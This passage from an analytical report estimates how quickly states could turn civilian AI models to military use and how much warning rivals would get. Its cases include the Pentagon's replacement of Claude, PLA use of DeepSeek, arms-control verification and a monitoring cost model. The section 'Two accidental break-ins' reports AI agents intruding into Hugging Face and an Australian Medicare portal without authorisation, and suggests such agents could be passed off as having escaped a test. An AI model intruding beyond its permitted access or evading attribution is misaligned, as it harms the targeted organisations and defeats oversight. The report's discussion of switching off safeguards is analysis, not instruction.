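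The other part is the supplier's contract, which can rule out uses the law allows. Hegseth's strategy gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts. Defense One took this to mean that AI would have to meet only the legal standard that applies to force in general. Once such a clause is in place, the department can move a model from drafting memos to planning strikes without asking the company again, so it has done part of the legal work years before anyone thinks of the particular use.

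Testing is the most tempting step to skip, but skipping it leaves errors in the model. Khlaaf and colleagues, who argue for keeping military systems separate from commercial models, point out that an opponent can often study the public model from which a military version derives. They warn that an attacker who queries it repeatedly may be able to extract some of its training data or build a copy. An army that waives testing in a crisis might therefore field a model quickly but face an enemy who understands its weaknesses better than the army does. Commanders might accept that risk for a system that sorts reports but not for one that selects targets.

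### Replacing Anthropic

The clearest recent evidence on integration is the Pentagon's attempt to remove Claude. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on all lawful uses. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the Pentagon kept using Claude in the war.

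A source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping the models was easy in itself. But Palantir's Maven Smart System, which had become the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, contained many instructions and automated procedures that people had built with Claude's coding tool, Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters on 4 March. A source cited by Air Force Times said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Some staff also put off the change because they were still using Claude to automate their work and developers did not want to lose the agents they had built.

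Joe Saunders, the head of one government contractor, thought certifying replacements for classified networks could take 12 to 18 months, according to Circlo. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in early June. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved, and that the Maven work had moved "months ago". The department said on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after Hegseth's order and more than five weeks past his deadline.

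But people who had worked with the department told the BBC that Claude was still part of Maven and was still in use the week before that statement, including for operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if Palantir had installed other models but some users kept using Claude. If not, Michael was wrong about the most important system in the transition. An outside analyst could therefore put the time for replacing Claude in Maven at a few months or at seven months, depending on which account they believed.

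Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems "are not just plug and play". That seems right, but engineering does not account for all of the 220 days. Staff liked the tool and were using it to fight a war. Anthropic was also challenging the department in court, and the appeals court in Washington did not rule for the department until 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. A government rushing to add a model would meet less resistance than one trying to remove a popular one.

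On the other hand, the department already had the networks, data links and analysts who used AI daily, all of which a state converting a purely civilian model would lack. If changing suppliers was hard even with these advantages, a first installation should usually be harder.

However, one of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees used Anthropic's Mythos models during the dispute. Anthropic announced the first of those models in April, well after Hegseth's order, so a new model from a banned supplier apparently reached military users within about six months, while the department was trying to remove its predecessors. Nobody has said which network it ran on or whether anyone relied on it for operations, but its arrival is hard to explain if every new version needs a long installation.

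### Chinese use of DeepSeek

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so the People's Liberation Army (PLA) can copy a model onto a closed network without the developer's help. The PLA does not need a contract for classified work, and a company that disapproved could not withdraw the copy. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. By March, according to the South China Morning Post, a PLA hospital had installed a version to help doctors with treatment plans. This took two months at most, though the only military aspect of the use was that the army ran the hospital.

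Evidence of combat use is much weaker. In February 2025 the state arms company Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioning DeepSeek and one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. A tender is only a request to buy, so it isn't evidence that a supplier delivered anything, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products described in such documents existed. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that a system using DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. That figure measures the program's speed, not whether a commander has the data to use it or would trust its advice.

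China's record is consistent with fast installation, but it is too limited to establish a fielding time for anything beyond hospitals and similar support work. The PLA does not publish how long its testing or authorisation takes. Open weights remove delays caused by the supplier, but not those caused by the army's data, command systems and training.

### A slow step or a cost paid once

People who think declarations give useful warning can point to most of these cases. Maven took eight months to reach its first users, Microsoft took 18 months to install GPT-4 on an isolated cloud, and adding ChatGPT to an existing website took nearly seven months. By their reasoning, a state that redirects a civilian model in an afternoon still has months of work to do, which gives a rival at least a chance to notice.

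The opposing argument is that armed forces do most of this work once. After engineers connect a network to the data and train the staff, the next civilian model only has to replace the last one. If so, a declaration gives warning the first time a state brings a model into military service and very little after that. Central Command's quick move from exercises to real targets supports this, as does the apparent arrival of Mythos. The department's 30-day target is evidence only of what the department intends to do.

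Separating the costs makes it easier to see where each reading applies:

fielding time ≤ shared work + work for the particular use + work for the particular model

Shared work covers the network, authorisation of the platform and general access to data, and takes the same time however many uses follow. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose this work takes 150 days, connecting and practising for one use takes another 60, and installing and checking one model takes 15.

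| What the state wants to field | Work left | Days at most |
|---|---|---|
| Its first model, for its first military use | All three kinds | 225 |
| A model already on the network, for a new use | Work for the use | 60 |
| A new version, for an existing use | Work for the model | 15 |

The argument that a state has to do the work of fielding only once is strongest for the case in the last row. The ChatGPT and Maven cases suggest that it fails when the supplier changes, because contracts, installation and procedures built around one model do not transfer automatically. The state then has to repeat at least some of the work for each new supplier and each new use. The argument also fails when new hardware is needed, since a better model does not produce more drones.

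A rival's warning time therefore depends heavily on whether the company that serves the hospitals also supplies the army. If it does, a new model for the hospitals might reach existing military users a few weeks later. If it does not, the months that ChatGPT needed are a better guide, though that delay may soon shrink. Hegseth's strategy requires new AI systems to let engineers replace components without the main contractor's help, and Michael said that depending on one model had been a mistake. A platform that already runs several companies' models should make the next change of supplier easier.

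An observer can judge whether a state has already done most of the work of preparing to field models by measuring how long each one takes to reach military users after its civilian release. Suppose three successive models take 200, 60 and 12 days. An observer who relied on the first lag would expect more than six months of warning, but the latest lag is only 12 days. The observer needs the date when a working unit began using each version, because announcements can mislead, as the White House's claim about the May agreements did.

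When the dates are secret, contracts can help a rival judge how far the work has gone. An order for servers and installation suggests that the work is just starting, while an order for upgrades or maintenance suggests that a system is already in place. If the terms allow any lawful use, the need for the supplier's consent will no longer delay a new task. Exercises are better evidence than user counts, particularly if a unit plans with the model under time pressure and then repeats the exercise with a different company's model. If the unit makes the change within days, a rival should leave the months spent on the first installation out of its estimate.

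## How long rivals take to notice and respond

A rival that knows another state's breakout time still has to estimate how long its own reaction would take. Fred Iklé, a strategist at RAND who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised the problem in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?" Debate then focused mostly on how to detect violations of an arms agreement. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes Iklé's objection that detection is not enough. A state may cheat even if it expects to be caught, so long as it thinks it can prevent or tolerate the reaction of other states.

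In an earlier RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé considered four consequences for a state caught cheating: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. According to Roberts, Iklé expected little of world opinion because its memory is short, and thought sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. Restoring the old balance would not deter much either, since the cheat ends up no worse off than before and gains if the response fails, a view Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He thought measures beyond restoration would deter better, but only if the injured country was visibly ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

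American governments built a similar concern into their test of whether a treaty is verifiable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable if it is confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Inspectors do not have to catch everything. Paul Nitze, who had advised the Reagan administration on arms control, told the Senate in 1988 that he had high but not perfect confidence in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. He thought the Soviet Union could not keep a militarily meaningful force in the field for long without giving some sign of it. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) spells out the other half of the test, which is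 whether remedies exist that could reverse the damage in time, so a treaty with excellent inspectors can fail if the remedy takes too long.

Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, add that negotiators normally designed these treaties to withstand a significant violation and leave the other side time to respond. Some of the limits had so little effect on either side's forces that exceeding them would probably have brought little military benefit. A declaration of AI use sets no limits, so it provides no such margin, and a rival can gain extra time to respond only through its own preparations.

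### Signal, attribution, decision and countermeasure

A 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, separated collecting information from judging how much the cheating matters and from having countermeasures ready in time (cited in Gan). For a converted AI model, the delay can usefully be split into four stages. A signal reaches the rival, analysts attribute it by establishing who is doing what and for what purpose, political leaders decide what to do, and the countermeasure takes effect. In the warning margin, the first two stages make up the detection delay and the last two make up the response time.

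The dispute over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile, which ended the INF Treaty, shows how unevenly the time can divide between noticing and responding. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) gives the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably begins developing the missile in secret |
| 2008 | The United States identifies activity that raises concerns |
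| Late 2011 | The Obama administration begins to tell members of Congress |
| 2013 | American officials raise the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly finds a violation |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile |
| August 2019 | The treaty ends after the United States withdraws |

The first signal came about eight years before deployment, but in June 2019, two and a half years after deployment, NATO's defence ministers were still agreeing to consider a range of measures if Russia did not comply. American analysts may have reached their conclusion privately well before 2014, so the table doesn't show how much of the delay was spent on attribution and how much on deciding what to do. It does show that most of the delay came after the first signal.

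Attribution was hard because Russia had divided the testing into parts that could each look lawful. It first flew the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. American intelligence had to establish that both tests used the same missile. Converting a civilian AI model to military use could look similar. A company might release a routine update while an army buys servers for what it calls office software, and neither event would stand out until an analyst connected them.

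Podvig and Woolf also blame the way the United States handled the accusation. It did not identify the missile until late 2017 or publicly describe the violation until November 2018, and it never gave Russia or the public the evidence that the missiles in the two sets of tests were identical. They contrast this with the dispute over a radar the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in breach of an earlier treaty on missile defence. The radar's position was plain to see, so the two sides agreed on the basic facts and argued about whether they amounted to a violation. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, and the Soviet Union suggested a definition of the edge that would have covered the site. It also said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but three members of Congress who visited in 1987 doubted it would do this well. The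 United States raised the matter in 1983, and in September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar. The six-year delay did little harm because the radar was unsuited to guiding missile defences.

*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a National Institute for Public Policy study framed as an answer to Iklé's question, covers four cases: Krasnoyarsk, Germany after Versailles, Iraq and North Korea. In a working paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian arms-control experts, Ifft calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

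Governments may also decide to do nothing. In 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, essentially an existing missile with more warheads, a change START would normally have forbidden. Podvig and Woolf note that the RS-24 let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise could not have. The United States apparently chose not to object, and the two sides agreed that a red-painted box on the missile's container would distinguish it from the older one.

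These disputes went slowly partly because nobody expected a few years' delay to lose them a war, so they are a poor guide to how fast a frightened government can move. They are better evidence that a government can be warned of a weapon years in advance and still have no response ready when it arrives.

### What an outsider could see

The steps of an AI conversion differ greatly in what they reveal. The entries below are judgments, since nobody has published a test of how well outsiders can detect such a conversion.

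| Step | What an outsider might notice | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions or looser safeguards | Almost nothing | None needed |
| Moving chips to military users | Slower civilian service, if the fleet is nearly full | A busy day |
| New scaffolding | Perhaps some hiring | Product development |
| Fine-tuning | Contracts for labelling military data | Work on an older system |
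| Installation on a military network | Contracts, server deliveries, security approvals | Office software |
| Training and exercises | Units practising, talk among many users | A routine exercise |
| New hardware | Factory work, deliveries, test flights | Replacing old equipment |

Rivals get more signals when more people and physical objects are involved. A single officer can prompt a model, and the only trace is in logs that the state or its supplier controls. To learn of it, a rival would need a spy or access to the computers that hold those logs. Installing a model on a closed network involves contractors, officials and delivery lorries. If the country publishes its military contracts, rivals can learn some of this by reading them, though secret contracts would leave fewer clues. New weapons are the easiest to detect because someone has to build them and usually test them outdoors.

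Inspectors might not do better than spies. International inspections of civilian nuclear programmes originally concentrated on the sites that states declared. According to Baker, they repeatedly missed undeclared sites, though the weapons programmes involved were all discovered or ended before they produced a weapon. Inspectors at a hospital's data centre could likewise confirm that the declared model was serving the hospital but miss a copy running elsewhere. Late discovery was tolerable in the nuclear cases because building a weapon took years, whereas a copied model discovered a month late may already be in use.

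The order of the steps puts the rival at a further disadvantage. Network installation, training and hardware leave the most signals, but a state can finish them in advance. A rival might see the servers arrive and the exercises take place two years before a crisis, when they are weak evidence of any intention to convert a particular model. The conversion day may involve only new instructions and redirected chips, which leave almost no signal. If the military use is a cyberattack, the attack may be the first thing the rival notices.

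### From a suspicion to a confident judgment

Because most of these signals have innocent explanations, analysts usually need several. Suppose, for example, that a rival thinks there is one chance in 200 that a conversion is under way, which is odds of 1 to 199. If the signals are independent, each one multiplies the odds by how many times likelier it is during a conversion than at an ordinary time.

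| Week | Signal | How much likelier during a conversion | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Civilian users complain of slow service | 6 times | 6 to 199 | 3% |
| 2 | The army places an urgent order for servers | 40 times | 240 to 199 | 55% |
| 3 | An intercepted message mentions the model | 10 times | 2,400 to 199 | 92% |

The detection delay for a conversion is shorter if the rival plans a low-cost defensive step than if it plans an accusation or retaliation. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of a conversion, multiplied by the harm the precaution would prevent, exceeds its cost. If extra checks on the rival's own networks cost 1 unit and would prevent 50 units of harm, they are worth making once that probability exceeds 2 percent, so the rival can act in the first week. If its leaders want 90 percent confidence before they retaliate, they have to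 wait until the third week.

The response takes even longer if the rival needs allies. Iklé thought the evidence of a violation had to strike the public as authoritative and impartial. Roberts describes how often American evidence later failed to meet that standard. The Reagan administration, for example, failed to win support for its "Yellow Rain" claims, which accused Moscow and its allies of chemical and biological attacks in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. Other governments may also find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to help punish the violator. They have even less reason to act if the violation does not threaten them. Middle Eastern governments, for example, showed little interest in getting North Korea to comply again with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

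Evidence about software would probably be harder to present than a photograph of a radar. A government might have obtained it only by breaking into the other side's computers, and could lose that access by publishing it. The accused state could also say that the evidence was forged.

### Two accidental break-ins

An incident in July 2026 gives rough evidence of how long it takes to notice what AI agents have done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, which gave outsiders a public signal five days after it began. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began. Hugging Face may have noticed the attack before disclosing it, but the disclosure came three days after the attack ended.

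The other case took much longer. On 18 June an AI agent entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days later. The government lost all of that time, though the dates alone do not show how much of it was spent discovering the intrusion and how much was spent deciding to report it.

If breakout takes 90 days, a nine-day detection delay leaves 81 days for a response and an 84-day delay leaves six. If breakout takes one day, rivals would detect it too late with either delay. Five days is also long compared with the attacks themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the simulated network Zero Energy took about 15 hours, so one agent could finish seven such runs in a row within five days.

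Both incidents were accidents, and neither involved a state trying to deceive a rival. OpenAI could examine its own systems and had every reason to want the answer, whereas a government investigating another state's model would lack both access and cooperation. A state planning an attack would also try to make it look like someone else's work. These differences suggest that attribution between rivals would take longer than nine days. But a government that fears an attack may watch its most important networks far more closely than anyone was watching a health portal, so it would see the first signs sooner.

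Because of the incidents, a state whose AI agents turn up in a rival's network can now also plausibly say that they escaped from a test. Even a rival that identifies the model within hours may need days or weeks to judge whether anyone ordered the attack.

### The price of a short window

Gan's model of a pause in AI development gives one way to calculate how closely a rival would have to monitor the other country. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country breaks the pause and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6.

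Monitoring exposes a breach at an average rate of m findings a month. The window, w, is the number of months within which a finding still comes early enough to matter, or breakout time minus response time. The chance that a breach goes unexposed for the whole window is e^(−mw). A country caught in time falls back to the race and its payoff of 1.0, so cheating is worth 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) on average. Complying is at least as good if

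2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw), or m ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w = 0.383 / w

Monitoring also has to be worthwhile for each country. It reduces a country's payoff by 27 units for each monthly finding, and the country gains 1.5 units by cooperating instead of racing, so it will accept at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556, findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.9, months.

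Gan does not consider windows of days, but the formula extends to them easily. The table uses 30-day months.

| Window | Findings a month needed to deter | Multiple of what states will pay for | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.032 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 6.9 months | 0.056 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 month | 0.38 | 7 | 10 |
| 1 week | 1.6 | 30 | 44 |
| 1 day | 11.5 | About 200 | 310 |

To just deter cheating with a one-day window, monitoring would have to expose a breach after 2.6 days on average, and each country would spend 310 units to protect a gain of 1.5. Even then, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of getting away with it. To hold that chance to 10 percent, a rival would need 69 findings a month for a one-day window and 0.19 a month for a 12-month window. Even the lower rate is over three times what either country would pay for.

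Gan's payoffs are assumptions. He writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and he also chose the monitoring cost. His paper is also about a pause in development, in which a state that cheats successfully gains a lead in building more capable AI. A day's use of a converted hospital model might be worth much less than that lead. For states to afford the monitoring that a one-day window requires, the payoff from an unanswered breakout would have to be no more than about 2.503, compared with 2.5 for complying. A payoff that low is conceivable for a use that brings almost no benefit on its first day, but not for a cyberattack that does its damage within hours.

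Gan also assumes that doubling the rate of findings doubles the cost, which seems reasonable for visits by inspectors but is questionable for an automatic log. A log is expensive to install, but reading it every day need not cost thirty times as much as reading it every month. He also counts only resources and leaves out the secrets a state gives away by being watched, which Vaynman and Volpe consider the main obstacle. The one-day calculation is therefore an illustration, and the factor of 200 should not be used as an estimate for declared uses. The inverse relation is more reliable, because for any payoffs ranked in this order, halving the window doubles the rate of findings needed to deter.

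In Gan's model, a slower response also shortens the time the agreement can last. In the main example, the two countries can sustain it until month 18.9 if a paused country can restart at once, until month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and until month 10.9 if it takes two. Once the response takes as long as the breakout, the window is zero and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout.

### A rival with models of its own

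Much of this pessimism comes from assuming that conversion is fast and response is slow. A rival with comparable models might respond as quickly as the violator converts, because its engineers can also loosen safeguards and move chips in an afternoon. A one-day breakout would not be hopeless for a rival that could respond in a day. How much this helps depends on whether the rival defends itself, matches the violator or retaliates.

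The argument is fairly good for defence against cyberattacks. Attackers did much worse in the simulated networks of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* when AI agents were defending. A model can also look for weak points in its owner's software and write repairs as fast as another model looks for ways in. But those defending agents were guarding the network from inside. A government that waits for a warning still has to get thousands of hospitals, banks and power companies to install the repairs, and a power station may delay them until its next planned shutdown. The defence works best if it is already running, and then the rival does not need the warning.

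A rival takes longer to defend itself against an opponent that has become better at analysing intelligence. It might have to move units, change its codes and break habits that the opponent has learned to read. Its own models could help it decide what to change, but they would not make moving troops and radios any faster.

Matching means converting a model of one's own to the same use. Suppose both states need B days to do this, the rival's detection delay is D days, and its leaders take q days to decide. Its response time is then q + B, and

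warning margin = B − D − (q + B) = −(D + q)

A rival that can convert its civilian AI as fast as the violator will still finish later, because it must first notice the violation and decide to respond. If detection takes 20 days and the decision takes 10, the rival is 30 days behind, whether conversion takes an afternoon or a year. Equal speed does limit the damage, because the violator's lead lasts only those 30 days. A lead of that length may not matter much for intelligence analysis in peacetime, but it could decide a short war.

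A rival can match the violator in time only if it is better prepared. If the violator needs 60 days and the rival, whose army already uses similar models, needs five, the margin is 60 − 20 − 10 − 5 = 25 days. If the violator's army is equally well prepared and also needs only five days, the margin returns to −30 days. Gan finds a related problem between countries that are more alike. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The capability that lets a state respond quickly also lets it break out quickly. Whether that makes a crisis more stable is a separate question from how much warning rivals get.

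Matching is also what Iklé called restoration, so it has the weakness he described. A violator that expects its rival to catch up after 30 days can still count on 30 days of advantage, or more if the rival hesitates.

A rival can still retaliate after the conversion is complete, by imposing sanctions or attacking in return weeks after it has been harmed. A negative warning margin is therefore less damaging for retaliation than for defence. But retaliation requires the most confidence about who did what, and the rival's own models may not provide it. The models can search network records quickly, but they cannot read the other state's private logs, and they may be little help in establishing whether an attack was deliberate. They also do not shorten an argument among allies about whether to impose sanctions.

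The violator must also believe the threat is real. In Gan's game, a country that discovers a breach prefers racing, worth 1.0, to waiting, worth 0.6, so its threat to restart is credible. He then uses the much higher risks from the scenario his model is based on, in which a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. With those risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, and no monitoring can deter a breach until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. A government that thinks its own hastily converted model is dangerous would have the same difficulty threatening to use it.

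## Worked estimates for four military uses

Suppose a state truthfully declares that hospitals and software firms use its general-purpose model, which is about as capable as the strongest models of late 2026. The state controls the developer and its data centres, and its armed forces have never run the model. A rival wants to know its warning margin for four military uses.

Each estimate covers the time from the day the government orders the conversion to the earliest point where a rival that had not responded would clearly be worse off. The estimates assume no hidden preparation.

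| Use | What the state has at the start | End point |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | A cyber unit with ordinary tools, but no access to the target | Serious damage to one network the rival depends on |
| Intelligence analysis and target selection | Military reports and pictures, but no secure network that can run the model | Several headquarters use the model daily to choose targets |
| Autonomous drones | A prototype that flies, but no trained unit | One squadron ready for combat |
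| Weapons research | Scientists and laboratories, and in the best case working production lines | The first finished weapon of a new type or version |

The next table gives a low and a high value, in days, for each input. S marks a value from a dated case or an official schedule, and A marks an assumption. Gan labels the inputs to his model similarly.

| | Cyber operations | Intelligence and targeting | Drones | Weapons research |
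|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repurposing latency | 1 (A) to 3 (A) | 5 (A) to 60 (A) | 14 (A) to 120 (A) | 30 (A) to 180 (A) |
| Fielding time | 1 (S) to 30 (A) | 60 (S) to 540 (S) | 210 (S) to 730 (S) | 730 (S) to 4,380 (S) |
| Overlap | None | All of the repurposing | All of the repurposing | None |
| Breakout time | 2 to 33 | 60 to 540 | 210 to 730 | 760 to 4,560 |
| Detection delay | 12 (S) to 85 (S) | 30 (A) to 180 (A) | 30 (A) to 180 (A) | 180 (A) to 1,095 (A) |
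| Response time | 2 (A) to 30 (A) | 30 (A) to 120 (A) | 90 (A) to 210 (S) | 365 (A) to 1,460 (S) |
| **Warning margin** | −113 to +19 | −240 to +480 | −180 to +610 | −1,795 to +4,015 |
| **Middle case** | −47 | +120 | +215 | +1,110 |

The lowest margin combines the shortest breakout time with the slowest rival, and the highest margin does the reverse. Both are unlikely, because every input would have to shift the margin in the same direction. The middle case uses the midpoint of each input's range, which is convenient for comparisons but isn't a forecast.

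Only 11 of the 32 input values are sourced, and those come from similar cases because no state is known to have carried out the conversion in question. All four ranges cross zero, so this evidence doesn't establish whether warning would come in time for any of the uses. The middle cases range from seven weeks too late for cyber operations to about three years of usable warning for weapons research.

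### Cyber operations, line by line

**Repurposing latency.** The developer switches off the safeguards and the cyber unit connects its tools. This takes one to three days.

**Fielding time.** The unit already has staff, computers and internet access, so it only needs time to break into the target and do the damage. The low value is one day, which is GPT-6.2 Astra's median run time, rounded up, against Zero Energy, a target with no security team. The high value is 30 days, for a target with good defenders.

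**Detection delay.** The delay runs from the start of the state's preparations until the rival detects the intrusion, which is the rival's first evidence. Detection takes an estimated nine days from the start of the intrusion if the rival is quick, as in the Hugging Face case, or 84 days if it is slow, as in the Medicare case. The total delay is therefore 12 days with three days of preparation and a quick rival, and 85 days with one day of preparation and a slow rival.

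**Response time.** Defenders might isolate the affected machines and repair the weak point in two days. The high value of 30 days applies to a rival that has to get many separate organisations to install a repair.

These values can combine in four ways, each shown as breakout time minus detection delay minus response time:

| | Quick rival | Slow rival |
|---|---|---|
| Fast attack | 2 − 10 − 2 = −10 | 2 − 85 − 30 = −113 |
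| Slow attack | 33 − 12 − 2 = +19 | 33 − 87 − 30 = −84 |

The margin is positive only if the target is hard to enter and the rival traces the intruder quickly. Those 19 days come from the network's defenders, who would have gained them against human hackers too, and not from the declaration about hospitals and software firms.

A defender of declarations could answer that damage to one network seldom decides a conflict, and that a larger attack should usually give more warning. A state that wanted to disable twenty networks at once would have to get into all of them and stay hidden until the last was ready. If each intrusion had a 10 percent chance of being detected, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was detected would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. But many organisations run the same software, so an attacker whose model found one unknown flaw might enter many networks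 on the same day. The chances of detection would also not be independent, since intruders who evaded one set of defences would probably evade similar ones elsewhere.

### Intelligence analysis and target selection

Engineers can fine-tune the model while others build the secure network, so repurposing adds nothing to breakout time here. The low value for fielding, 60 days, comes from the Chinese military hospital that installed DeepSeek's R1. The high value, 540 days, comes from the 18 months Microsoft took to field GPT-4. Neither is a close match, because a hospital does not need links to secret reports and Microsoft was doing something for the first time.

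Breakout time also depends on how many mistakes commanders will accept. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three AI targeting systems used in the war in Gaza, set a precedent for acting on error-prone predictions, with great harm to civilians. None of the three is a general-purpose model, so they can't be used to estimate how long it takes to field one. But an army willing to act on unreliable output could skip much of the testing and finish near the low end of the range.

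Both the low and high values for the detection delay are guesses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that states may often trust their intelligence services to find the military sites that matter, but that some high-risk uses may not depend on any easily detected site. The 30-day value fits a case where servers arrive at a known headquarters, and the 180-day value fits a use with no easily detected site. The rival then needs 30 to 120 days to change how its forces move and communicate.

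### Autonomous drones

Most of the time needed for drones goes into physical work. LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone that the United States copied from an Iranian design, is a recent example with good dates. According to Forecast International's *LUCAS* (2025), engineers finished copying and flight-testing it earlier in 2025, and a rapid-employment task force took it on in September. The American command in the Middle East had a new unit for it by November, and the navy launched one from a warship on 16 December. Indiana National Guard's *Indiana Guard innovation accelerates timeline for Combat Attack System* (2026) counts seven months from a public demonstration at the Pentagon in July 2025 to combat use in February 2026, which is the source of the 210-day low value.

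The seven months began with a working drone and ended with a small force. Military Times' *CENTCOM launches new suicide drone attack force in Middle East* (2025) traces the design to a damaged Iranian drone captured several years earlier, so a state without a prototype would need longer. The Pentagon's wider programme aims to buy 300,000 cheap drones in four phases from early 2026, and Forecast International points out that units would have to learn to manage that many drones and set up new ways to maintain and supply them. The high value, 730 days, is the full two years that the Pentagon allowed for Replicator.

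LUCAS is evidence about building and fielding drones but not about putting a general-purpose model in them. Forecast International describes AI as a possible later addition. A state that wanted the declared model to control such a drone would also need suitable on-board chips and flight tests.

A model with 200 billion parameters, at one byte each, needs 200 gigabytes of memory just to store them. Hickey expected limits on size and power to keep most inference in data centres. He also thought armed forces would often value durability and reliability over speed, and would probably use older chips in the field. The state could run the large model in a data centre and send instructions by radio, but an enemy can jam the signal. Or it could use the large model to train a much smaller one that fits on board, but the declaration would not cover the smaller model.

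Flight tests limit how much AI can speed up the rest of the work. Suppose engineers need ten rounds of flying and correcting, and each round takes two days of coding and five days to prepare, fly and recover the drone. The ten rounds take 70 days, or about 50 if a model cuts the coding to an hour per round. The fielding values allow for a few months of such tests while the state builds the drones and trains the unit.

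The rival needs 90 days to move air defences it already has, or 210 days to build its own drones or interceptors at the pace of LUCAS. The middle margin, +215 days, depends heavily on the slow end of the fielding range. If a state fielded its squadron in seven months, a rival with middling detection and response would be 45 days short.

### Weapons research

The start of weapons research is harder to identify than its end, which is clear. The American Genesis Mission, which began with an executive order in November 2025, is building one AI platform for several kinds of research. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reports that its first 26 problems included seven on nuclear weapons and national security, although most public descriptions emphasised science. A declaration that such a platform served civilian science would be true but incomplete,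 and the state could start weapons work on it without moving anything.

The government expects AI to shorten this work. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science Technology Challenges* sets the goal of cutting the development of weapon components and systems from years to months. The first physical result was Aires Tide, an unarmed test vehicle designed with the help of AI and supercomputers. It made two successful test flights in May 2026, about six months after the order, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Announces Aires Tide, a National Security Innovation* (2026). The agency, which builds and maintains American nuclear warheads, says the work went seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. But Aires Tide is not a usable weapon, and because the agency doesn't say when the design began, the six months are not a measured development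 time.

Dated evidence on finished weapons points to years:

| Case | Time | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| B61-13 bomb | Under 2 years from announcement to first unit | A changed version of an existing weapon |
| American rapid nuclear programme | 2 years to a demonstration, 2 more to a fieldable weapon | An official aim |
| Pentagon's rapid route for other weapons | 5 years | An official aim |
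| Major Pentagon weapon programmes | Over 12 years on average | Current estimates for the costliest programmes |

The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA completes assembly of the first B61-13 nuclear gravity bomb* (2025) explains the short time in the first row. The plants had just finished making the previous version, engineers had decades of data, and managers combined some of the design reviews. The low fielding value is this case's time rounded up to 730 days. Even that slightly understates the time to fielding, because the first unit still has to reach the air force after assembly.

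The rapid nuclear programme comes from *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (Williams, 2026). Williams, who heads the agency, told Congress that its production system lacked the capability and capacity for its expanded work. He expected production of the W93, a new warhead, to start only in the mid-2030s.

The last two rows come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). GAO, which audits the government for Congress, expects the 12-year average to rise because several programmes have postponed interim steps without moving their delivery dates. It also doubts the five-year route. Of 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technologies, and GAO found that some programmes finished it without a weapon ready to field.

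AI shortens a programme only as far as design was holding it up:

total time = other work + design time / speed-up

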